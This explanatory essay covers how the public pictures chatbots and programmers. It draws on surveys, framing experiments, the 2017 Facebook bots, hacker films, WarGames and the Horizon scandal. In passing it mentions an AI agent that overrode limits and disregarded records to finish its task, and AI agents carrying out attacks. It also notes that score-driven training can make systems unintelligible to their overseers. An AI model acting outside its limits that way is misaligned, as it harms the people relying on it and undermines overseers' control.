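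Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* describes a September 2025 survey. Among 353 US adults, 37% thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% thought it probably or definitely does not, and 16% weren't sure. Beliefs about an AI's intentions may affect how people react to an incident more than beliefs about its consciousness do. A reader who thinks the hospital agent meant to defy its owners will be alarmed whether or not she thinks it felt anything.

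People may be quick to see intentions because of how human minds evolved. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, suggest that someone who hears a rustle in the leaves is safer assuming it is a lion than the wind, and that chatbots trigger the same habit. Everyday speech makes it harder to measure how often people see intentions in chatbots. Many of the interviewees in CNTI's study said that a chatbot "knows" or "thinks" things. Some were plainly using shorthand, but this way of talking led others to assume, wrongly, that the chatbot had read and understood the sources it cited.

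The best evidence on what shifts these beliefs comes from two experiments by Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults with little technical background to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools for jobs such as summarising text, and the third presented them as companions that might connect with people. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

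The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 across the other three groups. Ratings of cognitive capacities rose from 4.47 to 5.00 and ratings of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15, while ratings of bodily capacities such as tiredness stayed near the bottom of the scale. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what the video said.

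The machine video matters more for the claim about public ignorance because it explained the answer that most people in the Searchlight survey missed. Compared with watching nothing, watching it did not make people see less of a mind in language models, but it did make them feel more positive about the technology (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they want (5.15 against 4.70). These results give little support to the idea that a lesson on word prediction will calm people who see a mind in the machine or alarm people who are complacent.

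The second experiment, in August 2025, showed the same videos to 604 new participants, and the companion effect appeared again. These participants also answered hard factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were wrong or self-contradictory. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But when Theta contradicted itself, viewers of the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants overall. Knowing how a model works may make people slightly more alert to visible signs of error.

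The experiments measured beliefs and answers to low-stakes questions soon after participants watched a short video, and no participant read about an incident. A few minutes of framing can shift how people see AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Years of advertising or science fiction might shift it more, but that is a guess.

The effect of experience is also unclear. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it was conscious, whereas in Rapp and colleagues' study, it was the experienced users who treated it as a machine. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, participants who had seen the tool or companion video gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities if they had already worked through Theta's answers, which contained faults. Smooth conversation may encourage belief in a mind while visible mistakes discourage it, which would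 reconcile these results. It is also possible that people who already see a mind in ChatGPT enjoy talking to it more, and so use it more.

### The Facebook chatbots of 2017

The story about Facebook's chatbots "inventing a language" relied almost entirely on the mind model. The researchers had built pairs of bots to bargain over a few books, hats and balls, and each item was worth a different number of points to each bot. The bots first learned from several thousand negotiations between people. They then practised with each other, and the training favoured whatever earned more points.

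The scoring did not reward good English, so the bots' wording drifted when both kept learning at the same time. One produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training, for example by holding one bot fixed while the other learned. They mentioned the drift as a technical detail in their June 2017 paper.

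By the end of July, news sites in several countries were reporting that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had created a language humans couldn't understand. Some added that the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI, and that researchers stop programs all the time.

Some of what the headlines reported was true. The bots' wording had become hard to follow, the researchers had stopped it, and Batra had told a reporter that such agents can invent codewords, for instance by repeating a word to show how many of an item they want. Under the mind model, these facts became a different story, in which the bots wanted privacy and their makers feared what they might be saying. Someone who pictured a script or a set of rules would have had trouble seeing why it was news.

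The drift did show that a system trained only to raise its score can lose anything the score leaves out, including its intelligibility to the people in charge of it. Anyone who dismissed the episode as a bug would have overlooked this risk. A reader who understood it might reasonably have worried a little about later, more capable systems. The coverage therefore probably misdirected people's worry as much as it exaggerated it. It is unclear how many readers believed the coverage, because the headlines show only which mental model journalists expected to attract attention.

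### Feeling that one understands

People often don't recognise their own ignorance, which makes it more damaging. In a 2002 study, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, write out step by step how each one works, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were clearly lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as capital cities, film plots or how to follow a recipe, probably because people can more easily tell when they have forgotten a capital than when they have skipped a step in a mechanism.

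The illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts, perhaps because people mistook seeing the parts for knowing what those parts do. If so, it might be weak for software, which has no visible parts, though a chatbot's fluent replies might give people the same false sense of seeing how it works.

Researchers have tested the illusion on AI, but not on how chatbots work in general. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) gave people without technical training explanations of an AI system's individual predictions. Participants felt they understood the system, but felt this less after the researchers examined their understanding. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) compared medical decisions by doctors and by algorithms. They found that the illusion applied mainly to doctors.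 People thought they understood how a doctor reaches a diagnosis, but already saw the algorithm as a black box.

If that holds for chatbots, many people know they don't understand them, which fits the 53% who chose "not sure" in 2023. They could still overreact to an incident out of unease, but they would be less likely to insist on a wrong explanation when offered a better one.

A little information may remove this useful modesty. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings of language models' mental capacities than people who had watched none (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7). Viewers of the companion video were also more confident, though their ratings had moved away from everyone else's. This suggests that information can make people surer of their views, whether or not it makes those views more accurate.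 It doesn't test the illusion, because nobody had to explain anything afterwards.

More serious teaching has had mixed results too. In a study with 61 participants, Lincroft and colleagues compared two interactive tools that let non-experts explore the inside of a language model, and could not detect a difference in what participants learned. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Zhao and colleagues tested interactive lessons on four topics. The lessons helped with fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on language models fell in every group, including the one that had no lesson.

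### Whether word prediction is the right answer

A further problem with calling 28% of Americans right and the rest wrong is that predicting words is only part of what chatbots do. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that language models produce text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, but counts "just autocomplete" among the misconceptions. The phrase leaves out later training and features added to the finished product, such as web search, stored notes about the user or tools that act on the world. On a set of genetics questions, a model connected to scientific databases scored 0.83 out of 1, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, although all of them worked by predicting words.

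Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, which is close to an answer the 2023 survey marked as incorrect, so the database answer is less wrong than it was. But chatbots still compose the reply and can misreport what they found. The 45% who think a chatbot looks up the *exact* answer are therefore still mistaken about how the reply is produced, which is what matters most for trust.

Whether someone's picture of a chatbot is accurate also depends on the product. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), which looked for signs of misunderstanding in logs of real conversations, notes that one chatbot may have access to a company's documents but not to the internet, while another runs on the user's computer and can open the files on it. People have to revise their picture whenever they switch products or a product changes.

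Technical people also have misconceptions. Lin describes the belief that a model's good behaviour comes from a removable filter around a neutral core. Such filters exist, but most of the training that makes a model polite or cautious changes the same numbers that hold its knowledge. In the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, political censorship is partly in the model itself and partly in the app around it. Someone who thinks good behaviour comes only from a filter will expect a company to prevent the next incident by tightening it. This is a more sophisticated version of the mistaken belief that a chatbot follows rules written by programmers.

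Saying that a language model "only predicts words" can lead to under-reaction in the same way. A person who thinks this is all they need to know may conclude that a model cannot break into a computer or pursue a goal across hundreds of steps. But a model can do both by predicting words if software carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it. Lin warns that treating language models as mere parrots understates the risks, while treating them as persons shifts the debate towards questions such as AI rights.

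For an agent, a limited version of the mind model may even be the most useful one a non-expert can use. The newspaper reader who thinks "it was trying to finish its task, and the records were in the way" will predict the hospital agent's behaviour better than one who thinks only of word statistics, though she would be wrong to add that it resented its orders. A survey that offers a choice between a database, a script and word prediction cannot distinguish these readers. Someone who knows that chatbots predict words and concludes that nothing they do could be dangerous would get full marks on it.

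## How films and television portray programmers and hackers

People who work in computing often blame Hollywood for public misconceptions about their field. Their main complaints, according to *Hollywood, Hackers, and HAL* (Elkus, 2015), are that films misrepresent their work and spread a fear of technology that makes their jobs harder. The complaint about fear holds only if films mislead people in a fairly consistent way and viewers believe what they see. Several researchers have studied the films, more than have studied the viewers.

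### The stock figures

Most fictional programmers and hackers belong to a few types. One is the teenage intruder, who breaks into a computer out of curiosity and causes far more trouble than he meant to. The best-known example is David Lightman in *WarGames* (1983), a bored high school student who connects to a military computer he thinks belongs to a games company and almost starts a nuclear war. US lawmakers later cited the film in hearings on computer crime.

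The lone genius can build or repair anything. Tony Stark, in the *Iron Man* films, designed a circuit board at age four and later works out time travel in one night. The reckless inventor is a genius who keeps his work away from anyone who might stop him. In *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan Bateman builds human-like robots in a remote house that visitors can reach only by helicopter. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in science fiction films, traces this figure, the scientist who works alone and in secret, back to medieval portrayals of alchemists.

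Criminal programmers in film and television usually want money. In *Jurassic Park* (1993), the chief programmer, Dennis Nedry, switches off the park's security to steal dinosaur embryos. Rebel heroes break the law to fight something worse, like Neo in *The Matrix* (1999), who takes on the machines that have trapped humanity in a simulation.

Many characters fit more than one type. In *Hacking Hollywood*, Jecan (2011) notes that hackers in films of the 1980s and early 1990s often committed a crime by accident and then became heroes, as Lightman does. Jecan also says real hackers liked *WarGames* because it showed their activity accurately, but disliked *Hackers* (1995), probably because they felt it reduced their culture to fashion.

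In *From outcast to hero and back*, Dillon (2026) traces the portrayal of hackers across seven films and series and seven games. Dillon describes the hackers of the 1980s and early 1990s as gifted outcasts. Later in the 1990s they become stylish rebels, and from about 2000 to 2015 they are dangerous experts with doubtful morals. Since then the outcast has returned, with more attention to mental health, as in the series *Mr. Robot* (2015–2019). Dillon argues that no type ever disappears, and that writers return to whichever one suits the worries of the time, such as nuclear war in the 1980s or terrorism after 2001.

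These periods are hard to test because Dillon chose works that were clear examples of each one, and a critic who chose other works might divide the periods differently. Dillon also writes in James Cook University's *From introvert to hero* that "we don't know whether we should love or hate them". This mixture of admiration and fear is easier to confirm, since it appears in almost every film on Dillon's list.

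### Counting the characters

Famous characters may not be typical. Damian Gordon, a computer science lecturer in Dublin, noticed that many of his students had mistaken ideas about hackers. The popular image was of teenagers in their bedrooms, although research had put the average hacker's age at 27. He suspected that films were responsible.

Gordon (2010) collected film titles from books and websites for *Forty years of movie hacking*. He kept a film only if it had a well-developed hacker character whose hacking mattered to the plot. He left out cartoons, documentaries and films purely about codebreaking, and accepted science fiction only if the hacking was recognisable. *Star Wars* (1977) qualified because the robot R2-D2 breaks into the Death Star's computers. The final list had 50 films from 1968 to 2008, with 60 hackers.

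The films don't explain well why people picture hackers as teenagers. Lillington, in *Reeling in the hackers*, reports that only about a quarter of the hackers in them were under 25. About a third worked in the computer industry, 28% were full-time hackers and 20% were students. Gordon joked that it was "devastating" to realise that most movies portray hackers correctly.

He did find two differences from reality. Only 20% of the attacks in the films came from inside the organisation, while industry studies suggested the real share might be close to half. The films also made hackers unusually likeable, with 73% good characters, 17% bad and 10% somewhere in between. Viewers who learned about hackers from these films would probably trust them too much.

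Perhaps people remember a few films much better than the rest. Gordon counts *WarGames* the same as an obscure thriller, but he thinks it is the film that fixed the image of the young hacker in his bedroom in people's minds. This would be another case of the availability heuristic, in which one vivid example outweighs dozens of forgettable ones. If so, an accurate count of what films show can be a bad guide to what viewers take from them.

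*Who Makes AI?*, by Cave, Dihal and colleagues, reduced this problem by starting with 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. It found 142 films from 1920 to 2020 that featured AI. Of these, 86 showed or mentioned a total of 116 AI scientists or engineers, including some robots, aliens and companies. The study focused mainly on gender and found that only 8% of the 116 were female, compared with 22% of real AI professionals.

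They also classed 38 of the 116 (33%) as geniuses and 14 (12%) as child prodigies. In 19 films, a male creator built a human-like AI to fulfil a personal desire, most often to replace someone he had lost.

Geniuses are common in these films, but two-thirds of the AI scientists are not portrayed that way. In 32 films (37%), the AI is a company's product, which is closer to reality, but 22 of those films still put an identifiable scientist in charge of it. The films average only 1.3 AI scientists each, so audiences rarely see a large team at work.

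### What viewers could learn about software

These counts mostly describe who the characters are. The evidence of how films portray their work comes from individual scenes, which are easier to pick selectively.

Films often suggest that one person can understand a whole system. Nedry can disable an entire park's security, and in *Transcendence* (2014) a scientist takes apart an AI system her husband developed and rebuilds it to hold his mind. In a real company, even the shop's refund system would probably combine code by current staff, code by people who left years ago and free components that strangers published online. Inherited code of this kind was part of the Y2K problem. Each engineer usually knows a few parts well and relies on colleagues for the rest. Even people who break into computers are less solitary than they look on screen. Jecan quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle's description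 of hackers as "a culture of loners who are never alone".

Even the whole team that trained an AI model may be unable to explain why it took a particular action. Someone who expects one expert, like Tony Stark, to know the answer might hear a truthful "we don't know yet" as incompetence or a cover-up.

Many films also suggest that a skilled person can enter or repair any system in minutes. Gordon lists several fictional tools that open everything, including a "black box" in *Sneakers* (1992) that can decrypt any code. In *Superman III* (1983), a man gets into his employer's payroll system by typing "override all security". Some real break-ins are also quick, especially if an employee has chosen a weak password or opened a malicious attachment. AI agents can now carry out attacks themselves, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, so a scene is no longer absurd just because the break-in is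 fast.

Repairs can look quick too, because a team can often restore the previous version of a program within minutes. Finding out why the new one failed usually takes longer. Before releasing a correction, a careful team has a second engineer read it, runs automatic tests to check that nothing else has broken, and may try it on a small share of customers. For the shop's chatbot, passing those tests would not guarantee that the fault had gone. A viewer who has never seen this process may think that a company taking three weeks is stalling, or that one announcing a fix within an hour has solved the problem.

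In hacker films, the damage is often intentional. In the 2003 remake of *The Italian Job*, a hacker makes traffic lights fail to help thieves steal gold. Real traffic lights also fail because of bugs, poor maintenance or power cuts. In a software company, one person may decide what a product should do, another write the code, a third approve it, and a manager set the deadline. They share responsibility for the result, which may be one that none of them intended.

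Elkus blames the hack of Sony on the company having plenty of senior security executives but too few engineers, and he suggests that an overworked engineering team would make good drama. Screenwriters have little reason to take his advice because, as he admits, audiences don't pay extra for technical accuracy. Viewers used to stories about villains might respond to a case like Sony's by demanding harsher punishment for hackers, although hiring more engineers would do more to prevent the next attack.

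Films about AI, by contrast, often suggest that machines have intentions of their own and turn on their makers. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts named science fiction as the strongest influence on public ideas about AI. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They said that such stories tend to feature evil AI and "invisible programmers".

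Those are experts' opinions about the public. The public's own answers suggest a smaller influence, since few people in the Pew survey thought first of robots or science fiction when asked about AI. The idea of machines rebelling also has some basis, because agents do sometimes act outside their limits. But many machines in films want power or revenge, whereas the hospital agent was only trying to finish its task.

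The culprit tends to be a person in hacker films and the machine in AI films, so people who watch both won't necessarily be more inclined to blame one or the other. Their reaction to an AI incident may depend on which film comes to mind.

### Whether viewers believe what they see

The most direct evidence about viewers concerns hacking. For *The Effect of Entertainment Media on Mental Models of Computer Security* (2019), Fulton, Gelles and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the Washington, DC, area, favouring those with little technical background. Participants described what they thought hackers could do, then watched six clips in random order and explained what seemed realistic.

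One clip, from *Blackhat* (2015), showed a fairly accurate phishing attack, in which a fake email tricks an official into installing a program that records his typing. In another, from the series *NCIS*, two investigators try to fight off a hacker by typing on the same keyboard at once, and a colleague ends the attack by unplugging the computer.

No participant called the shared keyboard unrealistic, and several found the unplugging highly plausible. Most also accepted a scene from *Sneakers* in which a single chip unlocks the computers of the Federal Reserve, the national power grid and air traffic control. Overall, eight participants thought films and television portrayed computer security accurately, six thought the portrayal was mixed, and five thought it was mostly inaccurate.

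Participants often judged the clips by signs that had little to do with computers. Twelve took jargon they couldn't follow as evidence that a character knew the subject. Seven doubted a clip from *The Amazing World of Gumball* because it was a cartoon, although in some respects it was the most technically realistic of the six. One found *Blackhat* unconvincing partly because its star, Chris Hemsworth, seemed too good-looking to be a hacker.

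Twelve people, though, said something in the clips happened too quickly or too easily to be real. This is evidence against the idea that films have taught everyone to expect instant break-ins and repairs.

Many participants held beliefs that match common film plots. They thought hackers choose only important targets, victims would notice an attack immediately, and precautions are pointless because a good hacker can break anything. Each belief gives people a reason not to protect themselves. But many participants also knew that suspicious emails are dangerous, a danger shown in the film *Blackhat*.

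Showing that films caused these beliefs is harder. Five participants brought up fiction without prompting, and three named films and television when asked where their ideas came from. One man at first doubted that hackers could attack a power grid because he had never heard of a real case, but he decided it was realistic because he had "seen it in plenty of movies". But Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that fiction may teach such beliefs, reinforce existing ones, or both. A study of 19 people with no comparison group cannot separate these possibilities.

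Fiction is probably a minor source of information about security for most people. In an earlier US survey that Fulton and colleagues cite, 67.5% of respondents said they had learned about security from the media, and a quarter of those, or about 17% of all respondents, specifically mentioned fictional stories.

Baig, Kazan and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated the interviews with 23 people who had technical training or experience. This group was more sceptical. Fourteen found the clips very inaccurate, and 15 considered encryption secure. The group also found scenes of several people working together more realistic than scenes of a lone attacker doing everything.

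Their knowledge protected them only partly. Only five of the 23 mentioned the shared keyboard, and eight named fictional films or television as a source of their ideas about hacking. When asked about hackers' goals, a fan of one detective series suggested that hackers might use people's information to control them in a hostage situation. The comparison between the two groups is rough because both were small and the researchers recruited them in different places. The "technical" category was also broad, and ten of Baig and colleagues' participants had no experience of security from work or study.

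Fiction seems able to teach people when a story contains a clear, relevant lesson. Fulton and colleagues describe a study in which people who had seen a television storyline about syphilis were more likely to say they would get tested. They also cite a review of research on medical television that found good effects on viewers almost three times as often as bad ones. But medical programmes often have expert advisers, and Fulton and colleagues knew of no similar effort to make hacking scenes accurate.

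### Cultivation theory

Interviews about particular scenes could miss the slower influence of watching television over time. The communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed cultivation theory in the 1970s. It predicts that the more television people watch, the more their beliefs will resemble what they see on screen. *The Relationship Between Crime-Related Television Viewing and Perceptions of the Death Penalty* explains that, under the theory, this happens when television keeps showing the same picture of some part of life.

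In the usual example, someone who sees a murder on television every night may overestimate the chance of becoming a victim, which researchers call a first-order effect. *Does Really One in Ten Believe Capital Punishment Exists* distinguishes this from a second-order effect, such as being more afraid to walk alone at night. In the case of AI, believing that one programmer controls everything a chatbot does would be a first-order effect, and wanting to prosecute that programmer after an incident would be a second-order one.

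Researchers have long disagreed about how large these effects are and whether television causes them. In 1980 the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed survey data that Gerbner's team had used and found that the link between viewing and beliefs largely disappeared when he controlled for several viewer characteristics at once. Heavy and light viewers differ in age, income and education, for example, and any of these could affect how dangerous the world seems.

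Later reviews of many studies have put the average correlation at around 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. If half of a population watched a lot of television and half held some mistaken belief, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that 55% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers held it. Effects of this size are common in media research. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* gives about 0.10 for the link between social media or internet use and outcomes such as self-esteem, and about 0.21 for the effects of television violence.

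Defenders of cultivation theory argue that a small shift across a whole country can matter. They add that light viewers also pick up television's version of the world from the people around them, so the measured difference would understate television's effect. But a correlation of 0.1 could also come from an unmeasured difference between heavy and light viewers.

Cultivation theory fits programmers less well than it fits crime. Many television shows have no programmer in them, so hours of viewing are a weak measure of how many programmers someone has seen on screen. Portrayals are also inconsistent, since the hacker may be an outcast, a rebel, a thief or a saviour. Cultivation is more plausible for things that vary less from film to film, such as how few people do the work and how fast they do it.

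None of this research tests whether portrayals of developers affect how people react to a real AI incident, so that link is inferred. Gordon, Dillon, and Cave and colleagues studied the portrayals themselves, and the interview studies with viewers were about hacking. The closest experiment, by Chen and colleagues, used short videos about language models, but these were explanations rather than stories, and the experiment did not involve an incident.

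Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by randomly assigning people to watch a scene with either a lone programmer or a team, giving everyone the same news report about an AI failure, and asking who caused it and what should happen next. Measuring the effect of all the films people had seen before the study would be much harder.

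## Two dramas that moved lawmakers

Twice, a popular drama about computers came shortly before a change in the law, and the public record shows fairly well what lawmakers knew beforehand. *WarGames* preceded a US directive on computer security and the country's first federal computer crime laws. *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama shown on the British channel ITV in January 2024, preceded an Act clearing hundreds of people convicted on evidence from faulty accounting software. Neither story involves a trained model, but both help test whether fiction leads lawmakers to react to the wrong thing.

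Two cases can't show how often dramas change laws, especially since these two are famous because laws followed them. *Hackers* and *The Net*, both released in 1995, also featured alarming computer crimes, but neither is known for changing a law.

### Reagan's question

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) uses interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what followed. The next Wednesday, Reagan met with national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks. During the meeting, he put down his notes, described the plot in detail, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told the president that the problem was much worse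 than he thought.

In the film, David Lightman finds the military computer by having his machine dial every number in an area until another computer answers. The screenwriters doubted that this would work, so they asked Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who had helped design software for the real air defence computer. Ware said that the system was supposed to be closed, but that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends.

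Ware had warned about the risks of networked computers in 1967, with little effect. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, was a friend of Ware's. He had also been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been getting into Soviet and Chinese systems, and reasoned that other countries could do the same to the United States.

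The film therefore seems to have corrected an under-reaction. It prompted Reagan to ask a sensible question, which people who understood the subject answered. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the episode one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. That is fair if "influencing" means getting a president's attention, since the film did not supply the policy.

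The policy came 15 months later in a classified directive, NSDD-145. It warned that the new computers were "highly susceptible to interception" and that hostile foreign powers were already breaking into them extensively. The government might have written something similar anyway, because the directive replaced one from 1977 on protecting telecommunications, but the film probably made the new directive come sooner and cover more.

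The most controversial part of NSDD-145 had no basis in the film. It put the NSA in charge of securing the country's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens, although the agency was barred from spying on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sponsored the Computer Security Act of 1987, which overrode it. If the directive was an over-reaction, it came from security officials who understood computers well and wanted more power for their own agency.

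### The computer crime laws

The film's influence on criminal law is easier to exaggerate. Members of Congress watched clips of it, and Film Comment's *Clickbait* describes anti-hacking bills introduced in 1983 to protect military and other government networks. But one of those bills, the Federal Computer Systems Protection Act, was a version of a proposal that had been before Congress since 1977. The bill never became law, so *Clickbait* is wrong that prosecutors later used it against Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who leaked US government secrets.

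Congress also had a real case to consider. In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught a group of young Milwaukee hackers, known as the 414s after their telephone area code, who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. One member, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, testified to a House subcommittee that September, at a hearing where members also watched part of *WarGames*. No federal law dealt specifically with hacking, which would have been a problem for Congress even without the film. Two of the group eventually pleaded guilty to making harassing phone calls.

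Congress passed the first federal computer crime law in October 1984. The House committee's report mentioned *WarGames* and correctly described the film's automatic dialling as realistic. The law was narrow, covering mainly national security secrets, financial records and government computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 added offences such as computer fraud, damaging data and trafficking in passwords.

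Critics have long complained that the 1986 Act is too broad. It punishes people who use a computer "without authorization" or who exceed the access they have, and for years it was unclear what that meant. On some readings, an employee who checked sports results on a work computer against company policy was committing a federal crime. Criticism grew after the programmer Aaron Swartz killed himself in 2013 while facing charges under the Act for downloading millions of academic articles.

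In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police officer who had searched a licence plate database for money. It ruled that he had not violated the Act, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. The Court warned that the government's reading would have criminalised "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

*WarGames* deserves little of the blame for this. The 1984 law covered few computers, and later amendments, particularly one in 1996, extended the offences to almost any machine connected to the internet. The film may have encouraged lawmakers to think of computer crime as breaking in. That description fits Lightman, who has no permission to be in the system, much better than Van Buren, who did. But lawmakers could have got the same idea from trespass law or from the 414s.

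A better criticism is that Washington responded to the hacking in *WarGames* but not to the film's warning about relying on computers. The film begins with a missile officer who refuses to turn his launch key during a drill he believes is real. The military then replaces the officers with a computer, which later mistakes a simulated war for a real one. Lightman's intrusion starts the crisis, but the crisis becomes dangerous because commanders have trusted the computer too much.

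This danger was real too. In November 1979, someone loaded a training exercise into the live warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. No hacker was involved. Reagan's question and the laws that followed were about intruders, and the public paid much less attention to misplaced trust in a computer's output. In Britain, innocent people later went to prison because of the same kind of trust.

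### The Horizon scandal

From 1999 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches across the United Kingdom. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most of those branches, had to make up any shortfall for which the Post Office held them responsible. If Horizon's records showed more money than the till contained, the Post Office usually demanded the difference. In England and Wales, it could also prosecute sub-postmasters itself, without going through the police.

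A 2015 fault that the High Court later examined shows how software could create a false debt. A sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen didn't change when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded a new transfer each time. After four transfers, it showed that the smaller branch had received £32,000, which was £24,000 more than the actual cash.

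Horizon was a conventional program, so engineers could trace the fault, and they found that it had occurred more than 100 times since 2010. Sub-postmasters could not trace it themselves because Fujitsu held the technical records and kept the log of known errors. Post Office helpline staff often told callers that nobody else was having problems.

Even someone who knew nothing about Horizon could have noticed that the number of convictions was odd. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, or over 50 a year. In the previous 11 years there were about 90 convictions, or eight a year, and most of those came after Horizon was first used in 1996. If Horizon had been a better accounting system that caught thieves whom the old one missed, investigators should usually have been able to find the stolen money,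 or signs that someone had spent it, and often they could not.

### The presumption that computers work

English law made it easier to avoid asking whether Horizon was at fault. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on dropping this requirement. Computer Weekly found that the Post Office had supported the change, calling the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

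The repeal took effect in 2000, according to the Law Gazette. Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as described in the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

The presumption originally applied to mechanical instruments. A broken watch is usually easy to notice, since it stops or shows the wrong time. But a program can handle a million sales correctly and fail on the next because two events happen in an unusual order. Mason (2025) points out in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that computer scientists do not presume all software to be reliable.

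How much the presumption contributed to the wrongful convictions is disputed. Solicitors Journal's *reimagining access to justice in a digital age* treats it as central, because the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon worked and sub-postmasters couldn't prove that it didn't. But *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the Post Office Scandal website, says its author knows of no proceedings against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. The government blames people who deliberately failed to examine and disclose evidence. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government also believes that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

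These accounts are compatible, because a presumption can affect a case without anyone mentioning it. For example, a lawyer might advise a client to plead guilty because the computer records look impossible to challenge. But in the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, some sub-postmasters were convicted on evidence from Capture, an earlier and simpler accounting program. The old rule evidently gave them little protection, so restoring it might not be enough.

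### Fifteen years of publicity, then four evenings

Computer Weekly exposed the scandal in 2009 by telling the stories of seven sub-postmasters. In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon had contained faults that could cause false shortfalls, and the judge compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one day. A public inquiry was also taking evidence, much of it on video that anyone could watch.

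The political response remained slow. By early January 2024, courts had overturned only 93 of the 900 or so convictions. At that pace of roughly 30 a year, overturning the rest would have taken more than 25 years. The pace might have picked up, but many sub-postmasters had not appealed, some because they no longer trusted the courts.

ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* on four evenings from 1 January 2024, and about nine million people watched it in the first days. It follows Alan Bates, who lost his branch after refusing to accept Horizon's figures and then spent two decades organising other sub-postmasters. Ministers soon promised to act, and on 10 January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a law to clear the victims. On 24 May, the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed the convictions it covered.

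The drama was one of several causes. In December 2023 an official advisory board on compensation had already urged ministers to overturn all the convictions, and a general election was due within about a year. As with *WarGames*, specialists had a proposal ready when the public and politicians began to pay attention. But they had been trying for years to get politicians to act, and without the drama it is hard to explain why politicians moved so quickly in January 2024.

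Parliament cleared people as a group, without examining each case, and ministers accepted that this would probably exonerate some who were guilty. To limit this, they required people to sign a statement of innocence before receiving compensation. Some lawyers also worried about politicians overruling courts. But the alternative was to leave hundreds of innocent people, some elderly, with criminal records for years. Judged by what was known in 2024, the Act corrected a long under-reaction at the risk of a much smaller over-reaction.

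Compensation has been slower. The government had paid about £1 billion to more than 7,000 people by June 2025, but *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes a process that still treated claimants as adversaries. *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reports that the advisory board now worries that legal regulators lack the powers to investigate the lawyers involved.

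The Act also left out about 100 sub-postmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions, with the Post Office's support, prosecuted over benefits fraud. In July 2026 Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported that the department's review of those cases was running late. The Act did not cover the Capture convictions either, which probably number fewer than 30. Ministers have agreed to compensate Capture victims, but the Post Office opposed the first Capture case to go to the Court of Appeal. In March 2026 the campaigning peer Lord Beamish complained, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, that the Post Office still seemed to be arguing "that the computer cannot be wrong".

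### The presumption after the drama

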